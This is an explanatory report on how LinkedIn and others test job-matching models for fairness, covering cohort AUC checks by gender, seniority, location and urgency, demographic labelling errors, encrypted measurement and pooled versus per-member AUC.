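# Fairness checks of job-matching models across gender, seniority, location and job-seeking urgency

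## How job-matching models rank jobs, and the check LinkedIn reported

A job-matching model uses machine learning to estimate how well a person and a job posting suit each other. Job platforms use these models to decide which of millions of postings each user sees first. The order affects which jobs people apply for, so some platforms also test whether their models work worse for some groups of users than for others. A common test divides users into groups, or cohorts, and compares how accurately the model ranks jobs for each.

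In 2025, LinkedIn published a brief account of a fairness check on a job-matching model. Its engineers compared the model's accuracy across cohorts defined by gender, seniority, location and job-seeking urgency, and judged it acceptable in every cohort. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). How much this result shows about fairness depends on what the model predicts and on what equal treatment means for people who are reading job adverts but not yet competing for a job.

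### From a profile to a recorded application

LinkedIn carries tens of millions of job listings, far too many for an elaborate model to examine while a user waits for the jobs page to load. *Learning to Retrieve for Job Matching* (Shen, Juan et al., 2024) describes LinkedIn's solution. A retrieval stage turns the user's profile and any search words into a query that selects a small set of plausible jobs. A ranking stage then uses a slower model to score each job in that set and sorts the jobs by score.

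The ranking runs in two parallel flows. One sorts jobs by how likely the member is to engage with them, measured by applications. The other uses an auction to rank promoted jobs, for which employers pay per click. A blending model then merges the two lists, taking the company's business objectives into account, so both the member's likelihood of applying and employers' payments affect which jobs appear at the top.

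Suppose a member applies for one job, scrolls past six and dismisses another. Each event becomes an example, which engineers use to train the model or later to test it. In *LinkSAGE* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier LinkedIn system, an example consists of a member, a job and a label. For job recommendation and search, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching*, label an example positive if the member applied. Their negative examples include jobs that LinkedIn displayed and the member skipped or dismissed.

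The relevant score is pApply, the model's predicted probability that a member applies for a job on her screen. If the model works well for the accountant, it gave the job she applied for a higher pApply than the seven she passed over. AUC measures how often the model gets that order right.

The labels are an imperfect measure of how well jobs match members. Applications are sixteen times rarer than skips or clicks in members' recorded activity, so positive labels are scarce. To compensate, Liu and colleagues trained the language model in their system on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Skips are also ambiguous, since a member may skip a job because it is a poor match or because something interrupted them. And members can't respond to jobs that the retrieval stage left out. If it left out a job the accountant would have loved, her history has no record of it, and an accuracy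 figure computed from that history won't reflect the omission.

In this example, the accountant is the viewer, the person who sees the platform's recommendations. She becomes a candidate when a recruiter searches for accountants and a model ranks her against other people. The same member can hold both roles, and LinkedIn's researchers apply different ideas of fairness to each.

### STAR and its fairness passage

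The system in the 2025 paper is STAR (Signal Integration for Talent and Recruiters), which produces numerical descriptions of members and jobs. The ranking models for several LinkedIn products take these descriptions as inputs, so STAR does not sort the accountant's jobs by itself.

Two models produce the descriptions in sequence. First, a language model with seven billion parameters converts each profile, résumé and job posting into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The engineers tuned this model on 4.5 million examples of members applying or not applying. The embeddings then go into a graph neural network, a model that works on a graph of linked items. LinkedIn's graph had 763 million nodes, such as members, jobs, skills, job titles and companies, and 12.3 billion links, such as "this member has this skill" or "this member applied for this job". The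 network computes each node's description partly from its neighbours. It can therefore describe a member with hardly any history using information from the nodes she is linked to, which is useful on a platform where many people look at jobs only now and then.

With the language-model embeddings, the graph network's AUC on validation data rose from 0.8447 to 0.8489. In a live test that split members into two equal groups, Liu and colleagues found 1.5% more applications site-wide and a 3.2% lower ratio of dismissals to applications. Three products use STAR's output, and the roles and labels differ among them.

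| Product | Viewer | What the model ranks | Positive outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job recommendation and search | Job seeker | Jobs | The seeker applies |
| Recruiter messages (InMail) | Recruiter | Members, as candidates | The member replies to the recruiter |
| Top Applicant Jobs | Premium job seeker | Jobs | The recruiter contacts the seeker after an application |

Liu and colleagues' entire account of the fairness check is four sentences at the end of the paper's offline results. They write that the models went through a rigorous evaluation for bias and fairness before public release, and that they evaluated the final model by gender, job-seeking urgency, seniority and location. They report that the AUC of pApply for every cohort was "within an acceptable range of baseline performance". Their one example, for gender, is a similar AUC for the groups labelled FEMALE_Urgent and MALE_Urgent.

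The paper does not give the AUC of each cohort, the number of examples in each cohort, any estimate of the uncertainty, the definition of the baseline or the tolerance (the largest gap the engineers would have accepted). A reader would need all of these to judge the result. The paper also does not define pApply, though its meaning is clear enough from the name.

The missing baseline is probably the most serious gap, because what the check tests depends on the baseline. Elsewhere in the same part of the paper, "baseline" means the older graph network, which has an AUC of 0.8447. If it means the same in the fairness passage, the engineers may have been asking whether the new model made any cohort worse off than before. If it means the new model's overall AUC, they were asking whether any cohort lags behind the membership as a whole. In an invented example, the old model scores 0.850 for urgent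 men and 0.800 for urgent women, and the new one scores 0.855 and 0.805. Both cohorts do better than under the old model, but urgent women trail an overall AUC of 0.849 by 0.044, about ten times the gain from STAR's embeddings.

It is also unclear which model the engineers tested. The graph network has its own AUC for job recommendation. But in the earlier *LinkSAGE* design, a lighter ranking network uses the graph network's output to score jobs live, and pApply sounds more like the output of that second network. A cohort's results could differ between the two networks because the live ranker also uses other features.

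The single example crosses gender with urgency, so the engineers looked at least once at a cohort defined by two traits together. The paper reports nothing on non-urgent women and men, and it describes the results for urgent women and men only as "similar", without a number. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues compare ways of sampling the graph, they give AUC to four decimal places and remark on a drop from 0.8341 to 0.8338.

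The passage gives LinkedIn's conclusion but no data that an outsider could use to verify it. This omission doesn't suggest that the check went badly. Companies have legal and commercial reasons not to publish cohort figures, and a paper about embeddings would naturally mention a fairness review only in passing.

### LinkedIn's separation of viewers from candidates

A framework that LinkedIn's researchers had published two years earlier offers the best available explanation for checking fairness to job seekers with an accuracy measure. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) divides fairness into equal AI treatment and product equity. Equal AI treatment requires the model's predictions to treat people alike, statistically, whatever their group. Product equity covers everything the company might do to make outcomes more even,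 such as nudging recruiters to widen a search.

The researchers give the example of a recruiter whose search returns 80 men and 20 women. Equal treatment permits that list if women make up a fifth of the qualified people and the model predicts qualifications as accurately for women as for men. Raising the women's share above a fifth would fall under product equity. The researchers concede that equal treatment alone can preserve an unequal status quo, and they call accepting this a conscious choice.

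Equal treatment requires different things depending on whether the model allocates something scarce. When it does, as in recruiter search and the feature that suggests new contacts, the researchers' standard is equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates. They test this with predictive parity, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. An earlier LinkedIn paper, *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), used the same notion of equal opportunity to measure gender bias in two of the site's recommendation algorithms.

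When the model doesn't allocate anything scarce, the standard is quality of service. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues define this as comparing each demographic group's model performance and product metrics with "an absolute minimum standard". Their examples include members who view job recommendations or search for jobs. This standard therefore applies when the accountant views her jobs page, but a different one applies when the recruiter looks her up.

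The framework's case study illustrates how fairness to the people being recommended has had more attention than fairness to the people viewing the recommendations. It examines People Also Viewed, a panel that suggests more profiles to someone reading one. The researchers found that the model underestimated how often contact with women would lead to a connection, and they spent most of the case study closing that gap for the people in the panel. They discuss the viewers only in a footnote, where they report seeing no gap and attribute this to the model using no features of the viewer. This explanation is weak because a list that doesn't depend on who is viewing it can still suit one group of viewers better than another, and men's and women's shares of the viewers differed by 29 percentage points.

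Liu and colleagues do not cite this framework, so any link between it and the STAR check is an inference, though a fairly good one. Both come from the same company, job recommendation is one of the framework's examples of quality of service, and AUC by cohort is the kind of performance metric the framework prescribes. LinkedIn researchers have since defined an AUC test by group and classified it as a viewer-side test of minimum quality of service.

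The check fits the framework less well in some details. Seniority and urgency are not demographic traits in the framework's sense. For non-demographic groups, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe a simpler routine in which engineers who find poor performance add group membership to the model as a feature. A range around a baseline also differs from an absolute minimum. Under the framework, STAR would also need a further test because the recruiter-message product ranks people. The STAR paper contains no predictive-parity result for that product, and the AUC of pApply does not show whether a recruiter finds equally qualified women and men.

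### The argument that would justify the check

No LinkedIn paper lays out in full why similar AUCs should count as fair treatment of job seekers. Put together from the framework and the STAR passage, the reasoning would run like this:

1. Showing a job to one seeker does not use it up for another, so recommending jobs does not ration a scarce good.
2. Where a model rations nothing scarce, treating cohorts equally means giving them comparable quality of service.
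3. The AUC of pApply measures that quality.

If all these premises hold, a model with similar AUCs across cohorts treats the cohorts equally, at least as viewers. Each premise is plausible, but LinkedIn's own papers give reasons to doubt each one.

Premise 1 is plainly true of showing a job advert, since a posting can appear to ten thousand accountants as easily as to ten. It is less plainly true of the job itself, which is what the accountants want. Shen and colleagues regard it as undesirable for the system to send too many applications to a posting with one or a few openings, because the employer then has more people to interview than expected. Once a platform considers how many applications each posting receives, choosing whom to show it to begins to look like an allocation. Promoted jobs add to the doubt, since each has a budget and the employer pays for every click. Whether premise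 1 settles the matter therefore depends on whether the opportunity is the advert or the vacancy.

Premise 2 requires more than the absolute minimum that the 2023 framework sets. If that minimum were an AUC of 0.75, cohorts at 0.76 and 0.90 would both meet it, but they would not be receiving comparable service. The STAR passage describes an acceptable range around a baseline, which seems closer to comparability, although this is uncertain without knowing the baseline.

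*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) uses a different idea of fairness to job seekers, defining bias in a job recommender as unequal access to vacancy suggestions. The paper describes FairAware, a tool that displays fairness measures for an algorithm matching vacancies to job seekers. Its makers built 10,000 candidate records with seven attributes, including age, gender, nationality and employment gaps, and tried the tool with 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. One of the measures changes a sensitive attribute, such as female to male, and checks whether the recommendation changes. A model could fail that test badly and still have identical AUCs for women and men, as long as each group tended to apply for the jobs the model ranked high for it. Unless "quality" is read very broadly, premise 2 covers only how well the model predicts a seeker's reaction to jobs, not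 which jobs she gets to see.

As for premise 3, an application is decent evidence that a recommendation was useful. Liu and colleagues prefer applications to clicks because applying takes effort, and people usually weigh their qualifications and career plans first. But an application reflects only the seeker's side of the match. *LinkSAGE* tracks "qualified applications", those in which the applicant matched the job's attributes, and Top Applicant Jobs is judged by how often applicants hear back. A model could have an excellent AUC for a cohort even if its recommendations consistently led that cohort to apply for jobs where employers never reply. The list a member sees also depends on the auction and the blending model, so it may be mediocre even if the pApply model ranks jobs well for that member.

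### What LinkedIn published afterwards

Two LinkedIn papers from 2026 give some indication of whether the company has since reported the missing detail. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer job-search ranker that re-orders the top 250 results. It reports a separate AUC for each action that the ranker's larger "teacher" model predicts, but the main text has no breakdown by cohort.

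Their figures do bear on premise 3. With the settings the engineers chose, the AUC for predicting applications rose from 0.792 under the previous ranker to 0.804, while the AUC for predicting dismissals fell from 0.956 to 0.943. Whether accuracy improved therefore depends on which action is being predicted, and a check on pApply alone would have shown only the gain. The new system also learns from a language model that grades how relevant each job is to the search, so LinkedIn's engineers evidently do not treat predicting applications as the whole of quality.

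The fuller account, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), covers race and ethnicity, which were not among STAR's four dimensions. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members had stated their race or ethnicity, so the researchers estimate probabilities from surnames and postal areas and add the stated answers after blurring them for privacy. Each member counts fractionally, so someone with a 70% probability of being Hispanic contributes 0.7 of a person to the Hispanic average. Encryption prevents the product team from seeing anyone's estimated ethnicity and the fairness team from seeing anyone's scores.

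Like the 2023 framework, the paper separates tests for candidates from tests for viewers. One of the viewer tests specifies the baseline that the STAR passage leaves open, which is the AUC for all members. It flags a group when this baseline exceeds the group's AUC by more than a preset tolerance. The test is one-sided, so it does not flag a group for which the model performs unusually well. Osoba and colleagues had designed this test but had not put it into use, and they give no value for the tolerance.

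The viewer test LinkedIn reported uses NDCG, a ranking measure that gives most credit for relevant items near the top of a list. The researchers applied it to a system that recommends items to members, described later in the paper as job recommendation. To estimate sampling error, they recalculated each group's NDCG on many random resamples of the data and used the range of results as a confidence interval. The 96% confidence intervals for all six racial and ethnic groups overlapped, and the researchers classed the system as low in bias.

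Every group's NDCG was below 80% of the figure for the full test data, which fits awkwardly with that verdict. The paper's formal rule compares each group with the overall figure, so any tolerance smaller than a fifth of that figure would have flagged all six groups. Osoba and colleagues attributed the gap to a mismatch of populations, because the group figures leave out members outside the United States and residents of some states. They based their verdict on the overlap between groups instead. That is a sensible fix, and it shows how much the result depends on the baseline, even when the baseline is stated.

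However, overlapping intervals are weaker evidence of equality than they seem, because intervals for small groups are wide and overlap easily. The researchers also acknowledge that members whose surname and address do not clearly indicate a group make any real difference look smaller. They do not report the six NDCG values or the widths of the intervals, so readers cannot tell whether the groups had similar scores or the measurement was too imprecise to detect a difference.

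## Cohorts by gender, seniority, location and urgency

To compare a model's accuracy across groups, engineers need to know who belongs to each group. For race, LinkedIn had to estimate this from surnames and postal areas. The four dimensions in the STAR check seem easier to label because members can state their gender and region and the site records applications, although some members have no label and others have a wrong one. A member's urgency label may also depend on how well the model has already served them.

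Gender defines a protected cohort, because discrimination law covers it. Seniority, location and urgency define contextual cohorts, which group people by circumstance or behaviour. In LinkedIn's 2023 framework, the simple remedy of adding the cohort to the model as an input is meant only for contextual cohorts. If a model works badly for women, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues want engineers to look for the cause first, then try remedies that don't use gender, such as better training data. Engineers should use gender itself only as a last resort. The two kinds of cohort are not fully separate, since a contextual cohort can contain a disproportionate number of people of one gender, age group or nationality.

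### Gender

If a model ranked jobs less accurately for women, a woman would have to scroll past more unsuitable jobs to reach each suitable one, and would sometimes give up first. To check for this, a platform can ask members for their gender or guess it from their names. LinkedIn has done both. According to Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, it had been asking members around the world for their gender for years before it launched Self-ID, a broader voluntary survey, in the United States in 2021. In an undated report on language at work, LinkedIn described gender data inferred from first names, with only male and female as categories. The STAR paper does not explain which kind of data was used to define its FEMALE_Urgent and MALE_Urgent groups.

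Stated gender is the better label for any one person, but people choose whether to give it, and those who do may use the site differently from those who don't. LinkedIn's researchers had this problem with race data and tried to correct for it statistically. Osoba and colleagues report that the corrected estimates were right in direction but unreliable in size, which is a serious flaw when a check passes or fails a model based on the size of a gap.

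Guessing gender from names covers more people but is less accurate for some groups than others. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 19,924 scholars who had stated their own identities. The best gender tool misgendered 43% of the Chinese women, and errors were 3.5 times as common for women as for men. Many Chinese given names belong to both men and women when written in the Latin alphabet, and the tools' training data includes few of them.

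Pipal and colleagues then tested five tools on 10,000 such names, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. Genderize.io, a service that looks up how often a first name belongs to each gender, labelled 79% of the names and agreed with the majority gender on 70% of those. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only 8% of the names and agreed with the majority gender on 85% of those. The two tools scored identically on the 735 names they both labelled, so Haiku's higher overall score came from leaving the harder names unlabelled.

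Leaving hard-to-classify names unlabeled replaces wrong gender labels with missing ones. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three tools, found that accepting only confident guesses disproportionately excludes people from Asian countries. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) reports the same weakness for East Asian names among 4.5 million scientists, and notes that the people hardest to classify become the least visible in evidence about inequality. A job platform that relied on confident guesses could therefore pass its gender check while learning very little about Chinese women.

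The tools do worst on nonbinary members. Every tool in the 2023 survey misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents. *Nonbinary Systems* (2020) observes that such methods, when used in gender research in planetary science, either give nonbinary people a wrong label or discard them. Asking people their gender solves this only if the fairness check uses their answers. In their case study, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues compared women with men and left out nonbinary members and those of unknown gender. These members still see a model's recommendations, so a fault that affected only them would slightly lower overall accuracy but would not show up in any cohort's results.

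Wrong labels also change the size of a measured gap. Suppose every member has a service score. Among the members labelled female, a share *a* really are women, and among those labelled male, a share *b* really are men. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the quality of service, then:

measured gap = (*a* + *b* − 1) × true gap

With *a* at 0.85 and *b* at 0.90, a true gap of 0.040 appears as 0.030, so a check with a tolerance of 0.035 would accept it. The formula is only a guide for AUC, which compares pairs of examples rather than averaging individual scores, but mixing two groups still tends to make their AUCs more alike.

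Labelling errors that are related to the outcome can bias an estimated gap between groups in either direction. Pipal and colleagues show this with 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race when registering. Treating each tool's best guess of a voter's race as fact understated the gap between White and Black voters in Democratic registration by 36% to 65%. But Haiku's labels overstated the 4.3-year age gap between White and Black voters by six years, partly because Haiku was especially likely to decline to label older Black voters.

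A platform that knows its error rates can partly correct for them. In the example above, dividing 0.030 by 0.75 recovers 0.040. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) builds on a similar correction to estimate each group's share of a ranked list, with a hiring platform as its running example. Suppose a classifier labels 24.5% of the listed candidates as women, and is known to recognise 70% of women and mislabel 5% of men. The corrected share of women is (0.245 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or 30%.

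The error rates come from people who volunteered their gender, and these people may not resemble everyone else. The people a particular search returns also differ from the general membership. Jaenich and colleagues address the second problem by running the same search over the volunteers and measuring the error rates on those it returns. This method beat earlier ones on a public search collection, but a platform can't learn much from it about the kinds of people who never volunteer their gender.

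### Testing a model without showing engineers the labels

The engineers who build a ranking model can learn how well it works for women without knowing anyone's gender. The 2023 framework included a client-server arrangement for this purpose. LinkedIn later built its encrypted system for race, and Osoba and colleagues expect it to work for other sensitive traits.

In this system, a testing team holds each member's probability of belonging to a group. The product team holds a test value for each member, such as a score for how well the model ranked her jobs. The calculation then runs in four steps:

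1. Each team encrypts its list of member IDs with its own key, and the other team encrypts that list again. The order of the keys makes no difference, so a member on both lists ends up with the same code on each. The testing team can match the rows without knowing whose they are.
2. The product team encrypts its test values with a scheme that permits arithmetic. The testing team can add the encrypted values together, or multiply them by a number it knows, but can't read them.
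3. The testing team multiplies each value by that member's group probability and adds up the results. It also adds up the probabilities alone, again in encrypted form.
4. The product team decrypts the two totals and divides the first by the second, which gives the group's average.

Suppose three members have test values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, and probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.5. The test values multiplied by their probabilities add up to 1.25, and the probabilities add up to 1.5, so the group's average is 1.25 / 1.5, or about 0.83. The testing team multiplies both totals by the same secret random number before handing them over, so the product team learns only their ratio.

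Even with encryption, someone could run the test repeatedly and work out how a particular volunteer answered, so LinkedIn first changes about 5% of the volunteers' answers at random. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues explain that analysts can correct for this noise because they know how much they added. Errors in guessing identity from names are harder to correct because nobody knows the error rate for members who never stated their identity.

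Osoba and colleagues found that testing the software cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable single-team system. That cost may be one reason companies check gender more often than race.

### Seniority and location

Platforms usually infer seniority from job titles, which can be ambiguous. In the STAR paper, Liu and colleagues give the example of Managing Director, which could be a director-level or vice-president-level title. They cite such ambiguities as a reason to feed whole profiles to a language model instead of relying on categories. A cohort check still needs categories, because every member has to be assigned to a seniority band.

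The paper does not list its seniority bands, and the choice of bands affects what a check can find. If the lowest band runs from interns to people with four years' experience, the average may hide that interns are shown pages of jobs requiring experience they don't have. Narrower bands would expose this but put more people in the wrong band. People with no current title, such as new graduates or parents returning to work, are hard to assign to any band, and many of them need a job more than most members do.

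Seniority overlaps with age, a trait that discrimination law often covers but STAR's four dimensions leave out. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) surveyed 246 job seekers through Denmark's largest job portal. Of these, 74 (30%) said they had faced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work. Age was by far the most common suspected cause, followed by gender. The question was about job seeking in general, not algorithms, and the respondents came from a panel that had agreed to be contacted, so the 30% figure may not hold for all job seekers. The survey is still a good reason to check age directly. An entry-level band can include both a 22-year-old graduate and a 55-year-old who is retraining, and a model could serve the graduate well and the older job seeker badly without changing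 the band's average much.

Location is correlated with ethnicity and national origin. Osoba and colleagues' race estimates became less accurate for smaller groups when they left out postal areas. A gap between regions may therefore be partly a gap between ethnic groups, and using region as a model input could bring in ethnicity indirectly.

The clearest published figures on location come from outside LinkedIn. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2025), in *OKRA*, compared their own graph-based job recommender with several others on recruitment data from the Netherlands. They measured accuracy by nDCG@10 (NDCG over the first ten items of a list) and subtracted the urban job seekers' score from the rural job seekers' score. A negative result means the recommendations were less accurate for rural job seekers. They also compared the rural share of recommended vacancies with the rural share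 of all vacancies (65.8%).

| Model | nDCG@10, all seekers | Rural minus urban seekers | Change in rural share of vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (word matching) | 0.3895 | −0.0006 | −0.1021 |
| Doc2Vec (older text model) | 0.3449 | −0.0857 | −0.0623 |
| e5 (general language model) | 0.4066 | −0.0668 | −0.0469 |
| conSultantBERT (recruitment language model) | 0.3933 | +0.0173 | −0.0347 |
| GraphTransformer (graph network) | 0.6531 | −0.0459 | −0.0708 |
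| OKRA, simplified | 0.6810 | −0.0423 | −0.0695 |
| OKRA | 0.7690 | −0.0660 | −0.0598 |

Five of the seven models performed clearly worse for rural seekers than for urban ones. The paper gives no margins of error, so the rural-urban differences for TF-IDF and conSultantBERT may not be meaningfully different from zero. Having fewer suitable jobs near the top of the list probably harms rural seekers more than urban ones, who have more openings within reach.

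OKRA and conSultantBERT complicate the premise that equal treatment means comparable service. OKRA has one of the larger gaps, while conSultantBERT slightly favours rural seekers. But the published figures imply that rural seekers score at least 0.70 with OKRA and at most about 0.41 with conSultantBERT. A test of comparability would rank conSultantBERT higher even though it serves rural seekers far worse, while a test against an absolute minimum, as in LinkedIn's 2023 framework, would rank OKRA higher.

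The last column concerns employers. Every model under-represented rural vacancies. TF-IDF did so the most, with rural vacancies making up only 55.6% of its recommendations, even though its accuracy was almost the same for rural and urban seekers. Checking accuracy for seekers alone would not have revealed this problem.

Schellingerhout and colleagues call the rural side the protected group, even though most vacancies are rural, because urban areas cover 15% of the Netherlands but have about 35% of the vacancies. They use "protected" as a term from fairness metrics, not discrimination law, and rural residence is a contextual cohort under this report's definition. They could not repeat the comparison on their second dataset, from the Chinese recruitment site Zhaopin, because its location data was not detailed enough. That dataset does record both where people live and where they want to work,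 which can put the same person in different cohorts.

### Urgency

Bad recommendations harm someone who has just lost her job far more than someone who is casually browsing. LinkedIn has long used members' behaviour to distinguish urgent job seekers from casual ones. *Learning to Rank Personalized Search Results in Professional Networks* (2016) describes a search system that treated members as job seekers if they had recently searched or applied for jobs. In the *LinkSAGE* experiments of 2024, Liu and colleagues defined an urgent job seeker as someone who had applied for at least one job in the past four weeks, and an opportunistic one as someone casually looking. They also reported results for an "Open to Job" group but did not define it.

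The STAR paper, which shares several researchers with *LinkSAGE*, doesn't define urgency, so the 2024 definition is the best available guess. That definition misses people who badly need work but have found nothing on LinkedIn worth applying for. Its labels also go out of date quickly. *PAIR* (2026), on recommending people to LinkedIn's Premium subscribers, notes that a member actively looking for a job this week may be networking passively next month.

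*LinkSAGE* is also the only one of these LinkedIn papers with separate results for each level of urgency. In a live test on LinkedIn's main job-recommendation service, Liu and colleagues added the output of a graph network to the existing ranking model and recorded these changes:

| Segment | Qualified applications | Dismissals per application |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | +3.2% | −13.8% |
| Open to Job | +2.8% | −24.2% |
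| Urgent | +2.6% | −25.3% |

Every segment improved, but the table does not show which was served best, because each figure is a change from that segment's own starting point. The segment that improved most could still be the worst served. The figures also cover only members for whom LinkedIn had little predictive data. Across the whole service, dismissals per application fell by 6.0%, less than in any of the three segments. The system came before STAR, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

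The definition of urgency creates a larger problem for an accuracy check, because applying for a job makes a member urgent and is also the event that pApply predicts. STAR's test data covered 15 days. If the engineers sorted members at the end of that period by looking back four weeks, anyone who had applied during the test would count as urgent. The other cohorts would contain no positive examples, so their AUC would be undefined. Sorting members before the test starts avoids this, but the urgent cohort still consists of people who recently found a job to apply for, in many cases because an earlier version of the model showed it to them.

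This affects how to read the STAR paper's one example, the similar AUCs for urgent women and urgent men. Comparing only urgent members holds recent job-seeking activity roughly constant, though one application and fifty both count as urgent. This is useful if, say, more men than women are actively applying, because comparing all women with all men would then mix the effects of gender and activity. But comparing only urgent members can hide a gap if gender affects who becomes urgent.

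In a hypothetical example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men all need a job, and the model serves 400 of the women and 200 of the men badly. Those 600 people see no job worth applying for, so they don't apply, while everyone else applies at least once. Four weeks later, the urgent cohort contains 600 women and 800 men, all of them well served. The check finds no gap, although women were twice as likely to be badly served. If half of the badly served people had applied anyway, they would make up 25% of the urgent women and 11% of the urgent men. The check would then find a gap of about 14 percentage points, still smaller than the true gap of 20 points (40% against 20%).

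Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues use causal diagrams to look for features missing from a model, and the same reasoning applies here. If gender affects urgency and urgency affects accuracy, comparing people at the same level of urgency removes that indirect effect. This is sensible if women and men differ in urgency for reasons unrelated to the platform. But if women apply less because the model serves them worse, the comparison removes part of what the check was meant to find. Reporting the share of each gender that counts as urgent would help distinguish these cases. In the first version of the example, 60% of women and 80% of men count as urgent, a gap that should be investigated.

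### Crossing the dimensions

FEMALE_Urgent is a crossed cohort because it combines two traits. Checking one trait at a time can miss gaps between crossed cohorts. Suppose four groups of equal size have average service scores of 0.90 for junior women, 0.90 for senior men, 0.80 for senior women and 0.80 for junior men. Women, men, juniors and seniors all average 0.85, so neither a gender check nor a seniority check would show a gap, even though senior women score 0.10 lower than senior men.

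The drawback of crossing dimensions is the number of cohorts it creates. With 2 genders, 3 urgency levels, 5 seniority bands and 10 regions, checking each dimension separately involves 20 cohorts, while crossing them all gives 2 × 3 × 5 × 10 = 300. Adding a nonbinary category raises this to 450, and also adding a category for members who haven't disclosed their gender raises it to 600.

Some of the 300 cells may hold few examples even though LinkedIn has plenty of data on average, because members are not spread evenly. The job-recommendation test set in the STAR paper held 30 million examples, an average of 100,000 per cell. Suppose women account for 45% of the examples, urgent seekers for 10%, the top seniority band for 2% and a small region for 1%. If these traits are independent, urgent women in the top seniority band in that region supply 270 examples. Assuming one example in 17 is an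 application, in line with the ratio in members' recorded activity, the AUC for this group depends on about 16 positives. With 300 cells to test, some will also show large gaps by chance alone.

Engineers can merge cells to get larger samples. To test how LinkedIn ranks people, Osoba and colleagues combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and everyone else into another, because comparing six categories separately would have required enough data for 15 pairings. The merged test is better at detecting a problem that all three groups share, but worse at detecting one that affects only Native Americans. Privacy is another reason to merge, since LinkedIn sets a minimum population size for these measurements.

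Another approach is to search for badly served cells without testing all of them. In a study of People Also Viewed, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues trained a decision tree to split the data where the ranking model's errors differed most, and stopped at eight cohorts so that people could interpret the result. Gender was among the top splits, both for the person being recommended and for the person whose profile was open. A tree this small is good at finding large groups with large errors, but it would probably overlook a small group, such as nonbinary members in a rural region, even if the model served them very badly.

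## Measuring ranking accuracy within a cohort with AUC

After sorting its members into cohorts, a platform needs to measure how well the model ranks jobs within each one. LinkedIn's engineers used AUC (area under the curve), which radiologists were already using in the early 1980s to judge how well imaging systems distinguished sick patients from healthy ones.

### Counting pairs

Suppose a member applied for three jobs that the model scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and skipped four that it scored 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each job the member applied for with each skipped job gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The 0.9 job outscores all four skipped jobs, and the 0.7 and 0.4 jobs each outscore all but the 0.8 job. So 10 of the 12 pairs are in the right order, and the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

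In general, with *n*₊ positive examples and *n*₋ negative ones:

AUC = (sum of *S* over all pairs) / (*n*₊ × *n*₋)

Here *S* is 1 if the positive example has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 if the negative example has the higher score. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, worked through a case with many ties. A radiologist had rated 109 brain scans from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans formed 2,958 pairs. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,487 of them and the same rating in 310, so the AUC was (2,487 + 155) / 2,958, or 0.893. Ties are rarer with pApply, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

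The name AUC, short for "area under the curve", comes from a second way to calculate the same number. A platform could recommend only the jobs scoring above a cut-off, and lower the cut-off step by step. At each step, an engineer plots the share of applied jobs above the cut-off (the true positive rate) against the share of skipped jobs above it (the false positive rate). The line through these points is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In the example, the curve rises to 1/3 as the cut-off passes 0.9, moves right by 1/4 at 0.8, rises to 1 by 0.4, and then runs flat to the right-hand edge. The area under it consists of one column of height 1/3 and three of height 1, each 1/4 wide, which add up to 10/12. The two methods agree because each skipped job adds one column, whose height is the share of applied jobs ranked above that job.

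Within-cohort AUC is AUC calculated using only one cohort's examples. But a cohort contains many members with separate lists, and the formula doesn't specify how to combine these lists.

### One pool or many lists

Pooled AUC compares every applied job in a cohort with every skipped job, even when different members saw them. Per-member AUC is calculated separately for each member's list and then averaged across members. The two values can be very different.

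Suppose a cohort has two members. The first applied for jobs scored 0.80 and 0.70 and skipped one scored 0.90. The second applied for a job scored 0.20 and skipped three scored 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22. The model ranked every skipped job above the jobs the same member applied for, so each member's AUC is 0, as is the average. Yet the pooled AUC is 0.5, because 6 of the 12 pairs are in the right order. All six pair a job the first member applied for with a job the second member skipped, and they are in the right order because the model scores all the first member's jobs higher. Those higher scores may be reasonable, since she applies more readily, but they don't help either member find a job.

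Pooling can also make a good model look worse. For example, one member may apply to a job scored 0.30 and skip one scored 0.20, while another applies to a job scored 0.90 and skips one scored 0.80. The model ranks each member's jobs correctly, but the pooled AUC is only 0.75 because the job the first member applied to scored below the job the second member skipped.

Such cross-member comparisons make up most of any large pool. In a cohort of 10,000 equally active members, only one pair in 10,000 consists of two jobs that the same person saw.

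Engineers in online advertising ran into this problem years ago. *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising* (2017) describes cases at Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where models with a higher AUC in testing did worse in production. The engineers responded by using Group AUC, which groups examples by user and advertising position, computes an AUC for each group and takes a weighted average. *Enhancing Personalized Ranking With Differentiable Group AUC Optimization* (2023) also found that Group AUC agreed better with live results than pooled AUC did. Some recent work, such as *SAILRec* (2026), on recommendation with language models, reports both a pooled AUC and a per-user one.

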